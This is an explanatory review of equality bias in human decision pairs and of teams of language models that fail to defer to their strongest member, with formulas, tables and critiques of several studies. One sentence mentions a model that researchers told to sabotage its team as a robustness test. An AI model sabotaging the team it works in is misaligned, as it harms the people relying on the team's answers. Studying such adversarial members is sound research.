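Later experiments have reproduced the gain for similar partners. Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020), in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, found it in this task and in one where people reported whether a faint patch was present. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* (2018) tested 18 younger and 16 older pairs, whose weaker members had on average 0.70 and 0.76 times their partners' sensitivity. For those ratios, the shared-confidence formula gives a pair 1.20 and 1.24 times its better member's sensitivity. The older pairs did about as well as the formula allows, averaging 1.25 times, and the younger pairs did somewhat worse, averaging 1.13 times.

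### Measuring the weights

These experiments show how well pairs did, but not how much weight each partner gave the other. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, estimated the weights directly and found them nearly equal, whatever the difference in competence. According to Bang's doctoral thesis, *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* (2015), the main experiment had 94 participants (30 in Denmark, 30 in Iran and 34 in China), all male students working in pairs. A University College London press release, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015), gives the total as 98.

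The partners did the patch task 256 times without talking. Each moved a marker left to choose the first display or right to choose the second, using up to five steps to show greater confidence. When they disagreed, the computer randomly picked one partner, who decided for both after seeing both markers. Both partners then learned who had been right.

The researchers assumed that the person deciding calculates

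D = p(self) × r(self) + γ × p(partner) × r(partner)

and chooses the first display if D is negative and the second if it is positive. Here r is the marker's position, from −5 to 5, and p is a running estimate of how often that partner is right, which starts at one half and changes with the feedback. The number γ measures how strongly the partner's opinion counts. For each participant, the researchers found the γ that best reproduced the person's actual decisions and the γ that would have made those decisions most accurate. The formula reproduced about 83 per cent of the decisions.

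A person with a γ near 1 treats the partner almost as an equal. The weights aren't exactly equal even when γ is 1, because the formula has already multiplied each opinion by its owner's estimated accuracy, but this multiplication makes little difference. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time counts only 1.25 times as much as someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas their log-odds weights differ by a factor of 2.7.

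The actual values of γ were closer to 1 than the most accurate values were. Chance may explain some of that difference, because the most accurate values were each estimated from a limited number of disagreements and so are more spread out. The direction of the errors is better evidence that partners weighted each other too equally. The weaker partners gave the stronger ones too little weight, and the stronger partners gave the weaker ones too much, though the weaker partners' errors were larger.

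The better partner adopted the other's answer in 41 per cent of the disagreements he settled, and the weaker partner did so in 50 per cent. If each settled half of the disagreements, the better partner's answer prevailed in about 55 per cent of them, so he had slightly more influence than his partner, whereas the reversed influence rule would have given him less.

According to Medical Xpress, the better partner was right in about 70 per cent of disagreements, so the "logical choice" for him was to adopt the other's answer 30 per cent of the time. That is true only if he can tell when he is wrong. If he gave way at random that often, he would be right in 58 per cent of the disagreements he settled (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 per cent if he never gave way. Without useful information from the confidence markers, he would be most accurate if he never gave way, and what people did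 was even further from the best strategy than the 30 per cent figure suggests.

### Feedback, money and wide gaps

Three further experiments in Bang's thesis tested simpler explanations. Participants might have lost track of who was usually right, so 11 pairs in Iran saw a running score of both partners' accuracy after every trial. The gaps in competence might have been too small to notice, so for 23 pairs in Denmark and Iran the researchers secretly added noise to the weaker partner's display throughout the session. Participants might not have cared enough, so 17 pairs in Britain bet 20 pence to £1 on their answers. In all three experiments, weaker partners still gave too little weight to their partner's opinion, and stronger partners gave too much.

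The test with money used small stakes. Participants received their winnings from only five randomly drawn trials, and the average bonus was £2.50 on top of about £15 for two hours. Larger stakes might have changed their behaviour.

The researchers picked Denmark, Iran and China because people there differ in how much they trust others. In a survey the thesis cites, 71 per cent of Norwegians and Swedes (standing in for Danes), 52 per cent of Chinese and 11 per cent of Iranians said that most people can be trusted. The weights did not differ significantly between the countries. The participants were male students doing one visual task, so the study is weak evidence for Medical Xpress's description of equality bias as apparently "a universal human trait".

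Mahmoodi and colleagues conclude that equality bias is particularly harmful when partners differ widely in competence. In Bang's analysis of the 47 pairs in the main experiment, the partners' combined departure from the best weights was larger in pairs whose sensitivities differed more, though the correlation was modest (0.32). The coin-toss formula gives the loss when partners have an equal say and also ignore each other's confidence. The pair's sensitivity is 5 per cent below its better member's if the weaker member has 0.9 of the stronger one's sensitivity, and 35 per cent below if the weaker member has only 0.3. Real pairs lose less because they do pay attention to confidence.

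### Following the more confident partner

Two people who don't know which of them is more competent can still follow whoever is more confident about each question. Asher Koriat tested this rule in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) by pairing the answers of people who had never talked to each other. Following the more confident person improved accuracy on questions most people got right and reduced it on questions most people got wrong.

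A short calculation shows why. Suppose each partner is right with probability q, independently of the other, and the more confident one is right in a share h of their disagreements. The rule is then right with probability

q² + 2q(1 − q)h = q + 2q(1 − q)(h − ½).

Following the more confident of two equally accurate partners improves on a single person only if the more confident one is right in more than half of their disagreements. If each partner is independently right 70 per cent of the time, and the more confident one is right in 65 per cent of disagreements, the pair is right 76 per cent of the time. But people tend to be surer of an answer that most others would also give. On a misleading question, such as whether Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital, the popular answer is wrong, so the more confident partner is usually the mistaken one when the two disagree. If each partner is right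 30 per cent of the time, and the more confident one is right in 35 per cent of disagreements, the rule lowers accuracy from 30 to 24 per cent.

Bang applied the rule to 29 pairs who had done the patch task together. When partners had similar sensitivity, the rule beat the better member and did as well as the pairs' joint answers. It did worse than the better member when the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than about 0.6 times the stronger one's. The theoretical limit is 0.41, but it assumes that both partners judge their own reliability correctly, and many people do not.

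Once the ratio fell below about 0.8, the pairs' own decisions were more accurate than the rule's. When partners disagreed, the pairs leaned towards the one whose confidence better predicted whether he was right. So people do discount a partner who is often confidently wrong, even if not by enough.

### Matching each other's confidence

Bang and Frith report that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which obscures differences in ability. Whether this harms the group depends on how much the members' abilities differ.

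If two equally sensitive partners add up their confidence reports, but one reports twice as much confidence as the other on the same evidence, the pair's sensitivity is (1 + 2)/√5, or 1.34, times that of either partner. It rises to 1.41 times if both use the same scale. But if the partners have sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, and the weaker one doubles his reported confidence to sound as sure as the stronger one, the pair's sensitivity falls from 0.92 to 0.72. This pair would do best, with a sensitivity of 1.04, if the weaker partner reported only 0.3 times the confidence he felt.

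Bang's results fit this reasoning. When he put both partners' confidence ratings on a common scale and then followed the more confident partner, pairs of similar competence became more accurate, but pairs with a competence ratio below 0.6 became less accurate.

Matching also appears to develop as partners work together. In the 2012 study by Bahrami and colleagues, partners who communicated only through confidence markers gave increasingly similar ratings over the session. In the last third, pairs with more similar ratings also gained more from working together (a correlation of 0.6 across 15 pairs). That was the only sizeable correlation of the six the researchers calculated, so it could easily be a fluke. In *Metacognitive Confidence and Communication in Dyadic Decision-Making* (2025), Blanchard similarly found that partners' confidence converged whether they talked or only saw each other's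 answers, but convergence was associated with improved accuracy only among those who did not talk.

Confidence matching may explain why a weaker partner sounds too convincing, but not all of equality bias. Participants gave a confident but inaccurate partner too much weight even when they saw a running score, which gave them a reason to discount his opinion.

### Responsibility and conflict

Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher on the 2015 study, suggests in the press release that people may be reluctant to take sole responsibility for a joint decision. If both partners have a say, they also share the blame for a mistake. But after each disagreement in the experiments, the screen showed whether each partner and the pair had been right, which immediately exposed anyone who had overruled a correct partner. This feedback may weaken Bahrami's explanation, because sharing the decision did little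 to hide who was at fault, or it may support it, by making people keener to share the blame. Testing this would take an experiment that changes who is answerable for the joint decision, and none of the four did so.

Partners may also want to avoid conflict or exclusion. A better partner who always overrules the other implies that the other's opinion is worthless, and the weaker partner may want to make some of the decisions to feel useful. This would explain why both partners weigh their opinions too equally. It also fits the finding that a visible score made no difference, since ignoring a partner is just as rude when you know he is worse. But the evidence is again indirect. The participants in these experiments did not talk during the task, so any conflict they were avoiding was not an open argument.

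Equality bias could also arise partly because people misjudge their own ability. The weaker partners' weights were further from optimal, as one would expect from the Dunning–Kruger effect. But the bias persisted despite the running score, which should have corrected such misjudgements, so they are unlikely to be the main cause.

Some common explanations for group failure fit the pairs' losses poorly. Bahrami and colleagues point out that partners always answered privately first, which rules out the kind of groupthink in which people never form their own view. Nobody gained by outdoing a partner, so competition is an unlikely cause. Both partners also saw the same feedback about who was more reliable, so the losses are unlikely to come from groups' tendency to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows.

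### When the better partner gets more say

Unequal pairs do not always do worse than their better member. In their 2012 study, Bahrami and colleagues gave the noisy display on every trial to the partner who had done worse in a preliminary test. Partners could therefore see from the feedback that one of them was much less reliable. Fifteen pairs talked over their disagreements and did significantly worse than their better members. Another 15 pairs could only show each other their confidence markers. They did no worse than their better members, and significantly better than the pairs who talked.

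When partners had equally clear displays, talking worked better than using markers. Talking alone let pairs clearly outperform their better members, while markers alone produced a smaller gain that fell just short of statistical significance. Pairs who did both gained less than pairs who only talked, perhaps because rating one's confidence distracts from the discussion. The researchers recommend talking when the weaker partner has more than about 0.6 of the stronger one's sensitivity, and using markers silently otherwise. A review, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012), likewise advises sharing confidence through free discussion only with a partner of similar competence. To follow this advice, however, partners must already know how far apart they are in competence, and a pair that knows this could simply follow its better member.

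The success of the silent pairs is compatible with the finding by Mahmoodi and colleagues that participants using the same markers gave the weaker partner too much weight. Mahmoodi and colleagues compared people's weights with the most accurate ones, and a pair can miss those weights and still match its better member, as the silent pairs did. When two people combine independent, unbiased estimates in a weighted average, the weaker one can have up to twice the best weight before the average becomes less accurate than the stronger one's estimate.

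Skipping the private answers can also reduce the loss. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, had pairs search for an odd item in a display. In one condition, partners answered privately and then discussed their disagreements, as in the earlier experiments. In the other, they negotiated a joint answer from the start. Pairs that had gained nothing in the first condition improved in the second, although pairs chosen for doing badly tend to improve anyway.

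The second experiment by Hertz and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers created the unequal pairs by secretly adding noise to one partner's display. These pairs also did better when they decided together from the start, in which case the more reliable partner dominated the decisions. When partners first answered privately, they gave the less reliable one too much credit. A likely reason is that people who have already committed to an answer want to defend it and feel rebuffed if overruled, while someone who saw little and has not yet answered can just ask what the other person saw.

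Bryan Bonner and colleagues reported in 2002 that larger discussion groups also used a member's expertise once they learned who had it. The Iranian pairs got much the same information from the running score but used it too little.

The type of question may account for part of the difference. Nobody can explain why one patch looked brighter than another, so a partner who disagrees can judge only by the other's confidence and past record. On a question that calls for knowledge or reasoning, an expert can give reasons, and the others can be convinced by them without conceding that they are less able. Bahrami and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most competent member dominated a group's decisions when the group received clear feedback about the correct answer, but clear feedback was not enough to produce this result in the patch task.

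Group size may matter too. When one member of a pair defers completely to the better one, that person has no say on any trial. In a group of five, four people share that position, so deferring singles nobody out.

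## Teams of language models with one stronger member

Language models can repeat the same discussion many times, and an experimenter can control what each of them knows. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used these advantages in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* to test whether teams of models that talk freely do as well as their best member. In teams of four, each model first answered alone. The models then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and gave final answers, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. An expert that never changes its answer has only one vote in four, so the team reliably recovers that answer only if other members also vote for it.

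In two of the tasks, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness, after a crash on the Moon in one task and after a fire on a yacht in the other. In the third, they ranked four candidates in a student election. The researchers made one member of each team an expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. A team's error is the number of places each item is from its correct position, added up over all the items. A random order has an average error of about 75 on the survival tasks and 5 on the election.

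| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Averaged over individual runs, the teams' errors exceeded the expert's by 79, 56 and 99 per cent when the expert was not named, and by 82, 59 and 74 per cent when the expert was named.

Pappu and colleagues split each shortfall into two parts. The part that naming the expert removes measures the team's failure to identify the expert, and the rest measures its failure to use an expert it knows about. On the survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference, so nearly all of the shortfall was a failure to use the expert. On the election task, naming the expert removed over two fifths of the shortfall. Teams that did not know who the expert was did worse on that task than a random ordering, because the information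 that all members shared favored the wrong candidates.

When all four members had the expert's information, teams did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion alone did not cause the losses. Human groups in some earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was, but the model teams with only one expert did not, even though they were told to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging.

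Pappu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the instructions is not the main problem, but their own test only partly supports this. An automatic search for better wording cut the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, which closed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert alone, who scored 13.6. The wording it found described the safest strategy as copying the expert exactly, which leaves the team little to discuss.

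### Compromise and deference

In one discussion, the expert gave reasons for keeping a portable heater low in the Moon ranking. A colleague called the expert's points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Another model labeled such moves in 88 discussions where the team knew who the expert was. The table gives the correlation between the number of moves of each kind and the team's shortfall. A positive number means that teams that made the move more often tended to do worse.

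| Move | Moon | Yacht | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

None of the correlations for the yacht task is statistically significant. The other correlations are consistent with teams averaging when they should have deferred to their strongest member, but they may overstate the harm from averaging. Each column combines teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, teams of GPT-4o-mini and mixed teams. If one of these models both compromises more and ranks items worse, the correlation would appear even if compromise did no harm.

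Larger teams fell further short of their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight members, the correlation between team size and shortfall was 0.32 to 0.46 when the expert was not named and 0.42 to 0.59 when the expert was named. Extra members similarly dilute an expert's final weight in the averaging models. The teams' tendency to compromise also seems to have limited the damage from a member whom the researchers gave the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team.

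These tasks favour deference, because the non-experts know little that the expert does not.

### Benchmarks and a stricter yardstick

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard questions written by specialists (Humanity's Last Exam), and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

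| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Best single model | Any member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues measure the shortfall against the table's last column, which counts a question as correct if any of the four models answered it correctly alone. Teams that were not told who the expert was fell short by between 6.3 per cent (MMLU-Pro) and 41.1 per cent (Humanity's Last Exam). The researchers describe this range as the loss "even when told who the expert is", but the table shows losses of only 3.7 to 24.2 per cent when the expert was named.

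The standard is also much stricter than the best member's accuracy, because it counts every question that at least one member answers correctly. A team that always gave its best model's answer on Humanity's Last Exam would still fall 39 per cent short of it. Some of that gap is due to luck. If four members guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68 per cent of the time.

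Teams with an unnamed expert scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points below the best single model on four benchmarks. With 100 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The team was clearly behind only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points. Its members also differed most on that benchmark, with scores from 33.5 to 73.5 per cent. The format of the discussion also mattered. Teams scored 70 per cent on MATH-500 when members read one another's answers and revised their own, and 71 per cent when members could skip a turn.

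Teams with a named expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers used the answer key, which no real team has, to choose the expert for each question. They named a member who had answered correctly, if there was one.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the two used for the ranking tasks were small and cheap even then. The results may not hold for newer models.

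### Voting and discussion

Teams that discussed the questions did better on all five benchmarks than a vote without discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Debate or Vote*, with teams of five copies of one small model. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in per cent, with the best of nine variants shown for discussion.

| Model | One copy | Discussion | Vote without discussion |
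|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 70 | 72 |

Most of the gain over a single copy came from voting. But for Qwen, the advantage of voting over discussion came entirely from an arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 per cent and discussion at most 84. On the other six benchmarks, voting and the best variant of discussion both averaged about 73 per cent.

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why discussion has little effect. In the model, each member keeps a tally for every possible answer. A member chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's tally, then adds one to the matching tally for each answer it sees, including its own. If all members start with the same chance of being right, that chance stays the same on average, however long they talk.

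A member who knows more than the others becomes less accurate under this rule. Suppose one member has a 90 per cent chance of being right, four others have 50 per cent, and each member's tallies add up to 10. After one round, the strong member's chance falls to about 79 per cent on average and the others' rises to about 53 per cent. The team's mean stays at 58 per cent, as it does in repeated averaging with symmetric influence. The result depends on correct answers being no more persuasive than wrong ones.

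That assumption is more plausible for copies of one model than for a mixed team, where a stronger member may have reasons that the others can check. A plain vote also wastes more of the strongest member's ability when that member is far ahead. This could explain why discussion helped the mixed teams, doubling their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. But discussion also gave each model several more chances to work through the question, which may account for some of the gain.

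### Stubborn members

In DeGroot's model, members can resist influence only by keeping more weight on their own current opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 adds a constant pull back to the starting opinion. Member i's next opinion is

γᵢ × (own starting opinion) + (1 − γᵢ) × (weighted average of current opinions),

where the *stubbornness* γᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If everyone's stubbornness is zero, this is DeGroot's model.

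Suppose Ruth starts at 508 seals with a stubbornness of 0.5, and Omar starts at 470 with a stubbornness of 0.1. Apart from the pull back to the start, each adopts the other's current figure. They settle where

Ruth = 0.5 × 508 + 0.5 × Omar

Omar = 0.1 × 470 + 0.9 × Ruth,

which gives about 504.5 for Ruth and 501.1 for Omar. They never quite agree, but Ruth has about 86 per cent of the weight in their average. If Omar had no stubbornness, both would end at 508, although Ruth listens to him in every round. Unlike in DeGroot's model, a team can therefore recover the opinion of a best member who listens to others, as long as that member is the only stubborn one and everyone else hears them, directly or through others.

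Bause and colleagues fitted this model to discussions among five copies of one language model. In most teams, each copy had different instructions, such as to act as a mathematician or a careless student. An opinion here is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The model fitted closely, though its 25 adjustable numbers per question make a close fit easier.

The most stubborn members had the most influence. Confident members were more stubborn and less likely to switch to the majority's answer. More competent members also tended to have more influence, but this link was weaker. The roles assigned to the copies also mattered, which suggests that members responded to how confident the others sounded. A team like this recovers its most competent member's view mainly when that member is also the most confident.

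An example illustrates Bause and colleagues' condition for a team to beat its best member. Suppose one model has a mean squared error of 0.2 on mathematics and 0.6 on law, another has 0.7 and 0.3, and the two subjects are equally common. The first model is the best member, with an overall error of 0.4. Always following the better model for the subject would reduce this by 0.15, to 0.25. If the team instead gives the better model 80 per cent of the weight on each question, the weight on the worse model adds 0.08 to the error, which is less than the 0.15 reduction, so the team still beats its best member. Equal weights add 0.20, so the team then beats its best member only if the spread between the two models' answers reduces its error by more than 0.05.

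When a team has a planted expert, the same member knows the most throughout, so the team gains nothing by changing whom it follows. Only the spread of opinions can then make up for the weight the team gives to its less knowledgeable members.

In Bause and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved on a plain average of the first opinions by about two percentage points on MMLU-Pro and hardly at all on a test of common sense. All the members were copies of one model, so the experiments provide little evidence about teams in which one member is consistently much better than the others.

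### Newer tests

Recent work with mixed teams shows the same difference between votes and estimates as the theory. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that on questions with definite answers, a vote among five different models was right 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.8 per cent for the strongest member. But when five models of similar ability made rough estimates of quantities, their average was off by a factor of about 28, compared with 63 for the best of them.

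Discussion can also improve on an average. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from different companies estimated the number of discs in a jar. The figure they agreed on after discussion had a squared error about 16 per cent smaller than that of the average of their first estimates. Copies of a single model gained nothing from discussion. This comparison does not show whether the three models also beat their best member.

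Teams can do much better if they learn how to organise their discussions. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), teams of three used practice problems to work out who should speak when and who should check whose work. On a new problem, a team held up to ten discussions of different kinds, and one member picked the answer with the best written support. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for their strongest member. Always choosing the best of the members' own answers would have given 59.0 per cent, so the teams sometimes found solutions that no member had found alone. More than half of the gain may come from extra computation, since the strongest member reached 58.7 per cent when given about as much computation as the whole team.

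Similar teams scored 72.8 per cent on knowledge and logic questions, whereas choosing the correct answer whenever any member gave it would have scored 79.6 per cent. At least one of their discussions produced the correct answer 87.9 per cent of the time, but the member who made the final choice often did not select it. Across eight benchmarks, teams improved most on their strongest member's score where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect reasoning.

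These teams also used older models, which the researchers chose because newer ones get nearly everything right on several of the benchmarks. Two studies from November 2026 use current models but measure other things. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores individual models on how well they work with partners, and ranks Gemini 4 Argon first. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) compares teams of robots with a single controller that sees everything. In a hospital setting, robots running GPT-6 Astra solved 88 per cent of the tasks using a structured form of discussion, while the controller solved 83 per cent. The controller is not a member of the team, so this result does not show whether teams of current models match their best member.
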